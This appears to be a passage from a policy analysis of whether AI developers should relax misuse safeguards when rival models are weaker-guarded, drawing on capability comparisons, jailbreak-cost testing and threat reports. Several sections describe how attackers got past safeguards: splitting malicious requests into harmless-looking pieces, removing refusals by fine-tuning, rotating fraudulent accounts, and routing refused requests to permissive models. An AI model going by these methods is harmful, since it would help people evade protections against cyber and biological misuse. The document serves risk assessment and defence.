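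### How OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing models

OpenAI made the clearest published comparison with rivals when it was deciding whether to release an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could train the larger model to reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

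Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. They compared the biology version with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse.

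OpenAI had rated o3 below High. The strengthened gpt-oss did worse than o3 on all but one of the in-house biology tests, and was only a point better on that one. It was generally the most capable of the open models, though often only by a small margin. It clearly beat the others on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, but its lead on a set of written questions was within the margin of error. In tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added minimal risk beyond that from existing open models, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

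OpenAI's researchers had strengthened only their own model, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could do with the other open models. The error made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, so it erred on the side of caution in OpenAI's decision. It would also do so for a developer using a competitor clause, since underestimating a rival's model weakens the case for relaxing safeguards.

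Comparisons with rival models go out of date quickly. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's tests, so part of the baseline was already outdated when OpenAI published. The comparison was also a further check for OpenAI, whose Safety Advisory Group had concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High even after the extra training. Under a competitor clause, the developer's model is already above the threshold, so a mistake about the rival would matter much more.

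### How far open models trail the best closed ones

Open-weight models are the rivals most likely to have weak safeguards. Whether they also give the same help as a more careful developer's model depends on how far behind they are.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the overall gap between open and closed models in days. He took an open model's score on an index of many tests and counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first matched it. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had matched Kimi's score 93 days before. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. On a different index, the research organisation Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

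The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found somewhat longer gaps. In spring 2026, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese open model, released in June, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

The best evidence on a specific danger concerns hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks and several cyber ranges. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the ranges it matched those released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because there were fewer of them, but they better reflect an attacker's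 need to keep a long operation going.

Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, came out a few weeks later and did better than GLM-5.2. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it got on average to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but that score includes credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, in any of the 41 cases, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 solved part of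 a test on which every public model had scored zero at the end of 2025, but the best closed models were still more reliable over long operations.

A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records that GLM 5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The existence of stronger closed models made no difference to an attacker for that task.

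Much less is public about biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI put GLM-5.2 a few months behind the best closed models in both cyber and biology. UK AISI warns that its cyber results do not show how models perform in other areas. A developer considering weaker biological safeguards would therefore have to test the rival's biological abilities itself, because it could not rely on the well-measured cyber gap.

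Taken at face value, these figures mean that no open model helps as much as a leading developer's newest model, though open models may well help as much as the one it released half a year ago. The first premise is therefore more likely to hold for a developer's older or smaller models, or for the easier tasks its newest model can do, such as finding a flaw rather than building a full attack on it. The premise could also hold for a closed rival at the frontier, but that rival's safeguards would then need closer inspection.

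### Comparing the strength of safeguards

In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to get past each model's safeguards reliably and obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) differ by more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack that FAR.AI tried, and it found no method that worked generally on either for less than an estimated $14,000. The safeguards failed on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both come from large American companies, so the less careful rival in a competitor clause need not be Chinese or open-weight. The $14,000 is only a lower bound on the cost of an attack, and an organised group could afford that much.

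Safeguard strength can also change greatly between releases. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as the other's. A poor result for one of a rival's models is therefore weak evidence about the rival's next model. UK AISI also found weaknesses in every system it tested, so a developer that wants to show a rival's safeguards are weaker than its own has to compare how much effort it takes to get past each, rather than just find a way past the rival's.

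Anthropic's classifiers are among the most heavily tested safeguards. The company spent thousands of hours attacking its first Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025. For the newer system, Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of attacks aimed at getting answers to eight dangerous questions. No attack produced answers to all eight that were as detailed as an undefended model's, and the system refused only 0.05% of real traffic. This is a strong result, but an attack that drew full answers to five of the eight questions would still count as unsuccessful. The result also doesn't cover every area, as Amazon's researchers showed when they got Fable 5 to identify software flaws. A rival's safeguards can be compared with this result only if equally skilled people attack its model with the same questions for about as long.

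General safety scores are a poor substitute. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives average scores from Stanford University's safety benchmark for models from six developers, ranging from 0.84 to 0.98. The averages differ only modestly because they combine five tests, and every model scored above 0.9 on four of them. On the fifth, HarmBench, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests, scores ranged from 0.40 for Grok-4 to 0.98 for GPT-5. One of the other four tests measures social bias, which is irrelevant to catastrophic misuse.

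The evidence that the leading open models have weak safeguards is fairly clear, at least in cyber. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten longer tasks that required it to build working attacks and stated no malicious purpose. A tester who used only the first 30 requests would have rated its safeguards as strong. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were right, so these results support the premise about weak safeguards but not the premise about equal help.

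Kimi K3 attempted all the offensive tasks that UK AISI and CAISI gave it, despite its safeguards. For open-weight models, all such results understate the problem, because users can remove any remaining refusals.

### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

A tester can observe refusals and blocked answers. But if a developer protects a model by not teaching it a dangerous skill, the tester sees only a somewhat less capable model.

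Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in two stages of the training, removed that material, and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It also trained a comparison version with the material left in. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the comparison version solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws. The released model solved 81%, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%.

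An outsider testing K3.1 Pro would find that it solves four in five of these tasks, and might reasonably conclude that Moonshot had taken no precautions. Only Moonshot has the other version, and the public knows about the removal because the company chose to describe it.

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Maier considers the effect smaller than Moonshot implied, and it would be hard to call the removal a safeguard comparable to Anthropic's or OpenAI's classifiers. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is another reason to doubt this kind of protection. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology-related material in that model's training, yet Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without the reduction.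 A developer that learns of such a protection still has to find out how effective it is.

As a second precaution, Moonshot limited what it would release, saying it did not want its open models to extend what attackers could do. It stated that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier points out that nobody outside the company can check this claim, since it rests on an internal test. Z.ai instead held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its cyber abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. UK AISI regards the time before an open model catches up as a chance for defenders to prepare, so a delay gives real protection, but testing the model after its release would not show that there had been a delay.

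### Two errors and the evidence that would expose them

A developer can overestimate what a rival's model can do or underestimate the rival's safeguards. Either error strengthens the apparent case for relaxing the developer's own safeguards, and a company that wants to relax them has a motive to make these errors. The opposite errors are also a problem, because they keep a safeguard in place when it may prevent little harm.

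GLM-5.2 is a good example of how a rival's model can look stronger than it is. Z.ai placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described tests by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, in which it matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. CAISI's results two weeks later depended heavily on the test:

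| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond, public science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, public coding problems | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench, CAISI's private coding test | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench, turning flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 on the science questions but scored little more than half as much on the exploit test. GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by about 6 points on the public coding problems but by 36 on the private ones. A model's training data may have included the answers to a public test, or its developer may have trained it specifically for that kind of problem. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

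The security companies and CAISI may all be right, because they tested different skills. GLM-5.2 could be as good as its American rivals at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. In that case, a developer might have grounds to relax a safeguard on finding flaws, but not one on building attacks.

A comparison can also mislead when the developer's own safeguards lower its model's scores. In SaferAI's evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that it could not finish the cyber test, while GLM-5.2 refused nothing. Treating those scores as a measure of ability would overstate the rival's strength relative to Claude. CAISI avoided this problem by running the American models with their outer safeguards off. The same approach is right for a competitor clause, because the developer needs to know what its model would offer a malicious user if it lowered the protections.

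To catch this error, a developer should look for private tests on which the rival falls behind, and for long tasks that its model starts well but can't finish, as Kimi K3 did on ExploitBench. The most direct check is to give the rival's model the tests that led the developer to rate its own model as dangerous. If the rival's model doesn't cross the threshold on those tests, the first premise fails, however close the two models are on a general index. The developer would also have to repeat the check for each new release. On Moonshot's test, Kimi went from 33.3% to 81% in about three months, so a developer relying on a July result would have badly underrated the rival by November.

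Underrating a rival's safeguards is harder to catch, because the rival often holds the missing evidence. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and notes that Z.ai's paid service might have given different results, especially for safeguards. This matters little for an open-weight model, since an attacker can also run it privately. But an attacker can reach a closed model only through the company's service, and some of the service's protections take time to act. A competitor that sent Claude a few hundred test questions over a weekend might never trigger the kind of monitoring that led Anthropic to cut off researchers in September 2026.

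Outside testing can't always show a developer how well a rival's safeguards work. SecureBio evaluated OpenAI models more recent than GPT-5.4 but did not systematically test whether a highly motivated user could get around their safeguards, so it left that question open. In China, a government-backed institute called CAICT has tested the safety of many domestic models, but most of the results are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A developer could learn from them that some Chinese models have weak protections, but not whether its rival's model is one of them.

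To find protections that a short test would miss, the developer can test the rival's ordinary service for weeks, using accounts that the rival has no reason to treat differently. If the rival closes those accounts, it has such protections. The developer can also ask the rival what it monitors and what it removed from its training data, then compare the answer with what outside testers find.

If the rival's model is open-weight, the developer can run a stronger test by training it further in the dangerous area, under secure conditions, and measuring how much ability returns and how much training that takes. Wallace and colleagues did this with gpt-oss but not with its rivals. If a little training restored what Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro, the removal would offer little protection against a capable attacker. The rival would have a real safeguard if the ability stayed low even after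 extensive training, and testing the model's answers alone could not have shown this.

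## Estimating how far total risk would rise

Suppose a developer has confirmed that a rival's model gives the same dangerous help with weaker safeguards. Lowering its own safeguards could still raise total risk, because some of the people it now turns away would not get that help anywhere else. How much the risk rises depends largely on how many of them would otherwise go to the rival.

### A simple model

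The estimate below is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. Each year M malicious users try to get help from the developer's model. The safeguards block a share b of them, and a share s of those blocked move to the rival. A malicious user has a chance q of carrying out an attack with the developer's model and a chance r with the rival's.

While the safeguards are in place, the users they miss carry out M × (1 − b) × q successful attacks, and the users who move to the rival carry out M × b × s × r. If the developer drops the safeguards entirely, all M users get help from its model and carry out M × q. The difference is:

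added successes = M × b × (q − s × r)

With 100 malicious users a year, safeguards that block 90% of them, and a 2% chance of success on either model, the results are:

| Assumption | Successes with safeguards | Successes without | Added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every blocked user switches | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 70% switch | 1.46 | 2.00 | 0.54 |
| 30% switch | 0.74 | 2.00 | 1.26 |
| Every blocked user switches, but the developer's model gives a 3% chance | 2.10 | 3.00 | 0.90 |

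The argument for relaxing safeguards assumes the conditions in the first row. In the last row, a lead of one percentage point over the rival's model adds more successes than would be added if the models were equal and three in ten blocked users gave up. Misjudging the difference between the two models can therefore matter as much as misjudging how attackers behave.

At a 70% switching rate, adding 0.54 raises the total by 37%. If the harm were severe, that increase would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's condition on overall risk.

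A developer will usually relax a safeguard only partly, and then b in the formula should be the drop in the share blocked. Lowering that share from 90% to 60%, with 70% switching, adds 0.18. The rival's remaining safeguards lower r. If its model is just as capable but blocks one malicious user in five, r falls to 1.6%, and relaxing fully adds 0.36 even if everyone switches.

### What the model leaves out

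The formula counts a break-in at one company and the release of a pathogen as one success each, so a developer would need a separate calculation for each kind of harm, with its own estimate of severity. An extra 0.001 successes a year would hardly matter for website break-ins but would matter a great deal for an attack that could kill a million people.

It also leaves out detection, which is possible on the developer's own servers but not on a private copy of an open-weight model. Suppose monitoring stops 30% of the attacks that the developer's model would otherwise help, so that q falls from 2% to 1.4%. If every blocked user would switch to an unmonitored rival, dropping the refusals while keeping the monitoring would reduce the total by 0.54.

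Other omissions make the formula's result too low. It holds M constant, but looser safeguards could attract people who had not tried before. It ignores delay, but if an attacker needs three months to find and set up another model, defenders may have fixed the flaw by then. It also assumes that each attacker uses only one model.

### Three conditions for unchanged risk

Williams and colleagues set out three conditions that must hold for misuse risk to stay the same after a developer lowers its safeguards to a rival's level. They assume the two models are equally capable, so q equals r.

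Attackers must first know about the rival's model. Williams and colleagues question whether they would, because information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public. They give the example of a terrorist who picks a well-known model over a more capable one with weaker protections. If the developer of the well-known model relaxes its safeguards, the terrorist becomes more likely to succeed, even though a better tool was already available. Relaxing safeguards could also alert attackers to what a model can do, and the public acknowledgement in OpenAI's clause might have that effect.

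Attackers must also be able to switch models easily. Williams and colleagues think they usually can, but rate this condition as questionable too, because moving from a closed model to an open one may require computing power and technical work.

The last condition is that attackers gain nothing from using both models. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely because models with different strengths may enable more harm together than either does alone.

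The first two conditions determine s, so evidence about real attackers can test them. AI companies publish some of this evidence in threat reports, which describe the accounts they banned and the misuse they found on their own services.

### Which models attackers have used

Attackers have had unguarded models to choose from for some time. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic study of "uncensored" models, which are open models altered to produce harmful content. It calls the scale of these models alarming. Criminals were already using them to run malicious services and sharing scripts for building cheap versions of their own on underground forums. The criminals on those forums clearly meet the first condition.

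Many attackers nevertheless used guarded commercial models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian espionage group, several extortion crews and a lone political hacker all used ordinary Claude models. Anthropic found almost no misuse of its more heavily guarded models, Fable and Mythos, though Fable had been available for only the last few months of that period.

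Some attackers went to considerable trouble to get access to commercial models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes groups linked to China that used tools to register premium accounts automatically and to pool accounts across Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. A Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. These attackers evidently didn't regard the available models as interchangeable.

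Even sellers who promised independence from the big companies relied on their products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes Xanthorox, a criminal toolkit advertised as a private, self-hosted AI. Google's investigators found that it ran on several outside products, including Gemini.

The reason for such choices is often unclear. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who used ChatGPT to write posts attacking American technology policy. They had to evade OpenAI's block on their country, although capable Chinese open-weight models were freely available. OpenAI could not tell why they chose ChatGPT.

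Research on cybercrime forums suggests one reason. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) found many requests for free access to "dark AI" services, usually advertised as models with the safeguards removed, but surprisingly little discussion of using them. Forum members had moved on to sharing jailbreaks for open models that run offline. The study describes these models as generally far lower in quality, slower and demanding to run. It concluded that commercial safeguards made large-scale criminal use harder for beginners.

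This is the best available evidence that many beginners don't simply switch. But it dates from March 2026, before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out, so the difference in quality has probably narrowed. Beginners can also avoid the hardware problem by paying a company to run an open model for them.

The popularity of guarded models among attackers is limited evidence about switching, because the safeguards often weren't stopping those attackers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose openly malicious requests were refused, so he asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. An attacker who can get enough help this way has no reason to switch. The share s concerns only people whom the safeguards do stop, so the most relevant cases are those where an AI developer refused a request or closed an account.

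### What attackers did after a refusal or a ban

The clearest case of switching involves biology. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked requests for help with a grant application to study changes that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the requests to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform's operators knew the blocks bothered their customers and had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. They later added a test that failed if such a request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model.

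Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. But the case weakens both doubts Williams and colleagues raise about switching. The scientists didn't need to know which model had the weakest safeguards or how to set it up, because the platform chose for them. One well-informed intermediary can raise the switching rate for many users who know little about the market.

Researchers at Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities to train their own model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Anthropic then saw them switch to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they judged the safeguards weaker. They were copying a model rather than attacking anyone, but they still chose between companies' models by comparing safeguards.

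An attacker who switches models does not always get the same help. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a hacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies with Claude's help. According to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools*, the hacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude stopped responding to some requests. OpenAI said its tools refused to comply, according to Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico*, but SC Media reported that an OpenAI model analysed the stolen data. Claude and ChatGPT both had safeguards, so this case is better evidence of how readily an attacker moves between well-known products than of a move to an unguarded one.

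A refusal may also fail to stop an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The wider programme ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers, but OpenAI did not establish whether one of them had replaced ChatGPT in the planning. The programme's staff may have written the plan themselves.

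Other users stayed after their requests were blocked. A researcher working on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers blocked the most dangerous topics on its stronger models, so the researcher did all of this work on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest. Anthropic estimated that these models gave mainly clerical help and much less uplift than a stronger model would have. The safeguards had lowered this researcher's q in the formula without sending the work to a rival, as far as Anthropic could see.

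A group in northern Yemen that was developing guided weapons also stayed with Claude. Anthropic blocked many of its requests, but the group hid the purpose of other requests and divided the work between sessions. After a rocket test that appears to have failed, its members returned within hours to find out why.

A blocked user can therefore do at least four things: go to a rival, disguise the request, settle for a weaker model from the same company, or give up. Only going to a rival counts towards s. Disguised requests are a reason to expect a lower b over months than in a short test, because a determined user has many chances to get one through.

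Bans were even less final than refusals. The operator of the biology platform returned to Claude within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Some users also move to a different company. OpenAI reports that an actor whose campaign it disrupted in 2024 was linked to an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025.

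So the first two conditions often both hold for organised and skilled groups. The forum study suggests that switching is a real obstacle for beginners, though nobody has measured how many it stops.

### What threat reports cannot show

Each company sees only its own users. When a developer refuses a request and the user never returns, its records don't show whether that person abandoned the plan or downloaded an unguarded model. An attacker who used only the rival's model from the start won't appear in the developer's records at all. The reports therefore overrepresent attackers who prefer commercial models and those who came back after a refusal, so they can't provide a figure for s.

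The companies acknowledge much of this. OpenAI repeatedly notes that it cannot verify what users did outside its platform. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that criminals had written an attack on a previously unknown software flaw, and it had high confidence that an AI model had helped. It did not believe the model was Gemini and did not identify another. Google could see the finished attack, but only the model's provider, if it had one, could have seen the attack being written.

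The published cases are also selected. Anthropic describes its examples as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. In a larger study, it recorded 13,873 observations of malicious activity from 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. According to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026), the study included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so it probably misses careful attackers who left little evidence.

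Very few of the cases involve catastrophic misuse, either. Most concern theft, espionage, fraud or propaganda, where an attacker loses little by failing and can try again with another tool. The threat reports don't show whether someone preparing a biological weapon would be more determined to find an unguarded model, or more afraid of relying on an unfamiliar one whose mistakes they could not recognise.

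Developers could count at least some of the people who moved by comparing records, checking whether the email addresses, payment cards and servers behind accounts blocked at one company later appeared at another. OpenAI made its link to the 2024 campaign using details that Anthropic had published. Such checks would miss anyone who moved to a privately run open model, which is probably the most important destination. A board asked to approve a relaxation should therefore see the result for several switching rates, because a single figure would hide most of the uncertainty. In the example above, the addition is 0 with full switching and 1.26 with 30% switching.

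### The value of monitoring one's own users

A developer that can detect malicious users can do more than refuse their requests. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how staff detect and investigate suspicious activity, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, and use the findings to improve the safeguards. Anthropic also shares findings with governments and other AI companies.

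This can reveal things that nobody else can see. A social media company usually finds a propaganda campaign once the posts are circulating, while an AI company may see the operators choosing targets and writing the material. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme used Claude to write quarterly progress reports and told it to describe the toxins vaguely. Anthropic argues that AI companies will increasingly have information about such threats that governments lack.

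The operation against Takaichi came to light in the same way. OpenAI learned from the user's later editing requests about a much larger effort against critics of the Chinese government, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. It would have learned none of this if the user had edited on a private copy of Qwen. Banning an account also does little to stop someone who uses private models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards and kept working after Anthropic banned the account, because it ran on local models.

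This gives some support to the calculation in which relaxing safeguards lowered total risk. If refusals drive dangerous people to models that nobody monitors, a developer might do more good by answering them and watching what they do.

A developer can't take back an answer, so monitoring helps most with long projects that require many requests, and least when one answer provides the missing step. Attackers also hide their activity, so the 30% detection rate in the example could easily be too high. The lone political hacker ran his campaign for a month on stolen access keys, mixing his traffic with that of the keys' rightful owners, and the biology platform sent requests through a service that kept no record of their content.

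A developer can sometimes refuse to help with a dangerous project and still find out about it. Anthropic's classifiers blocked the chikungunya requests, which prompted the investigation. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi, but the user came back with other work, and the company still found out about the campaign. A developer that relaxes a classifier could keep running it in the background to flag requests without blocking them, so that it can still detect dangerous projects.

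### Skilled attackers

The best reply in favour of relaxing safeguards is that averages are misleading because attackers differ in skill and determination. The most skilled and determined are the most likely both to find another model and get it working, and to succeed in an attack. If the safeguards mostly stop beginners who would have failed anyway, they prevent much less harm than one would estimate from the number of blocked users.

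The invented example can show how large this effect might be. Suppose the 90 blocked users consist of 80 beginners and 10 skilled attackers, and that the two companies' models are equally helpful to each group:

| Group | Blocked users | Chance of success | Share who switch | Added successes if the developer relaxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beginners | 80 | 0.5% | 30% | 0.28 |
| Skilled attackers | 10 | 14% | 100% | 0 |

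The average chance of success is still 2%, and about 38% of all blocked users switch. Using those averages in the formula gives an addition of 1.12, four times the true figure of 0.28. So even good evidence that most blocked users give up would not show that the safeguards prevent most of the harm. The behaviour of Z.ai's researchers and the biology platform fits this reply well.

But this depends on the rival's model being just as useful to experts. Skilled attackers are best able to exploit a stronger model, and open models still trail the best closed ones by months. If the developer's model gave them a 21% chance of success and the rival's only 14%, relaxing safeguards would add another 0.7 successes, for a total of 0.98. Some criminals and state-backed groups put effort into getting access to premium or unreleased models, which suggests that they expect such a difference.

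The reply also depends on beginners remaining ineffective, but the main worry about AI is that it will make them capable. Anthropic reports that a single hacker with stolen keys got into at least 14 organisations, the kind of campaign that once needed several skilled people. If better models tripled the beginners' chance of success to 1.5%, relaxing safeguards would add 0.84 successes from that group alone.

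The strength of the reply therefore depends on what the safeguard is for. It is fairly persuasive for a cyber safeguard meant to stop professional intruders, if the rival's model is as useful to them as the developer's. It is much less persuasive for Anthropic's biology classifiers, whose stated purpose is to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Experts may well find that help elsewhere, but the developer would still have to estimate how many novices would too.

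## What happens when every developer reasons this way

The estimate in the previous section assumes the rival's behaviour stays the same and measures how much one company's decision would add to the risk. But other developers are making the same calculation, and a company that lowers its safeguards changes the result for them too. Williams and colleagues argue that standards could erode in this way even if every company judged its rivals' models perfectly. In a race to the bottom, one developer drops its safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid losing business. In a "boiling frog" dynamic, developers take small steps that each look justified, and nobody notices how far the total risk has risen.

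### One defector and three followers

The previous section's invented figures can illustrate how a race would work. Suppose three careful developers each attract 100 malicious users a year and block 90 of them. Anyone who gets help has a 2% chance of carrying out an attack. A fourth company has dropped its safeguards, and 70% of the blocked users switch to its model. The three careful developers then relax their safeguards one after another. Each time, users still blocked by the others have another well-known model to try, so assume the share who switch rises to 80% and then to 90%.

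| Stage | Successful attacks a year | Added by the latest step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three keep their safeguards | 4.38 | |
| One has relaxed | 5.28 | 0.90 |
| Two have relaxed | 5.82 | 0.54 |
| All three have relaxed | 6.00 | 0.18 |

Together, the three developers' decisions to relax raise the total by 37%. The last developer to relax adds only 3%, and its board could fairly decide that this was not a meaningful increase, but the figure is that low only because the other two have already relaxed.

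The developer that moves first would also underestimate its effect if its board used the simple formula from the previous section, which counts only the developer's own users. Those users account for 0.54 of the added harm. The other 0.36, two-fifths of the total, comes from people whom the remaining two developers refuse and who now get help from the first.

A race could even start with no company moving first, if each relaxed its safeguards because of what it expected the others to do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors' future systems, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Anthropic's old clause allowed this because it covered a rival that was merely on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI's clause makes it less likely by requiring the company to confirm what the rival has already done.

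OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival also limits how far it can relax its safeguards. If every developer except the defector made and kept that promise, they could not undercut one another, and all of them would stop just above the defector's level. That level could still be very low, and a worse defector could lead them to relax their safeguards again.

The commercial gain from relaxing safeguards may not last either. If customers move to whichever company relaxes first, the others win them back by relaxing too, and each company ends up with roughly its old share of the market. The lasting effects are fewer refusals for honest users and more risk for everyone.

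So far, weak safeguards at one company have not visibly led others to weaken theirs. No developer has announced relaxing its safeguards in response to GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. However, both models trailed the best closed ones, and an unguarded model at the frontier would be a harder test of whether other developers keep their safeguards. Developers could also weaken safeguards gradually without announcing it.

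### Five steps of 10%

Suppose developers accept any step that raises total risk by no more than 10% over the last accepted level. If the risk starts at 100, five steps of 10% take it to 110, 121, 133, 146 and 161. Nobody has approved an increase of more than 10%, but the risk has risen by 61%. If the developers had instead agreed to stay within 20% of the starting level, the second step would have exceeded the limit.

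After eight steps the risk would have more than doubled. The growth is exponential because each step adds a percentage of a larger total. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this result if developers use existing models as their baseline while the number of new models rises every year. It says that comparing a new model with others on the market can be useful, but argues against making that the only comparison.

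Percentages can also hide the size of the added risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A 61% increase would hardly matter if the yearly risk were 1 in a million, but if it were 10 in 1,000, the increase would add 6.1 in 1,000.

Some of the steps can come from provisions other than competitor clauses. Williams and colleagues point out that Meta weighs a model's benefits when deciding how to release it, if the model falls below Meta's critical threshold. Meta might reasonably accept lighter safeguards because the benefits are large. Another company could then use Meta's model as its baseline and lower its own safeguards, even if its own model had no comparable benefits.

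A company can also take several steps alone if it measures each model against its previous one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls this a slippery slope for open-weight models in particular. Since nobody can recall published weights, each open release raises the baseline permanently.

Open and closed developers can also raise each other's baselines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes matching the precautions for an open release to how the model's abilities compare with those of the best closed models. It argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats abilities that are "already cheap and accessible elsewhere". That is a good argument when the abilities are accessible, but a closed model may have a dangerous ability that its safeguards keep from most users. If the open developer compared only abilities,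 its release would seem to add nothing new, even though it would be the first to offer that ability without safeguards. The closed developer could then cite the open model as a reason to relax its own safeguards.

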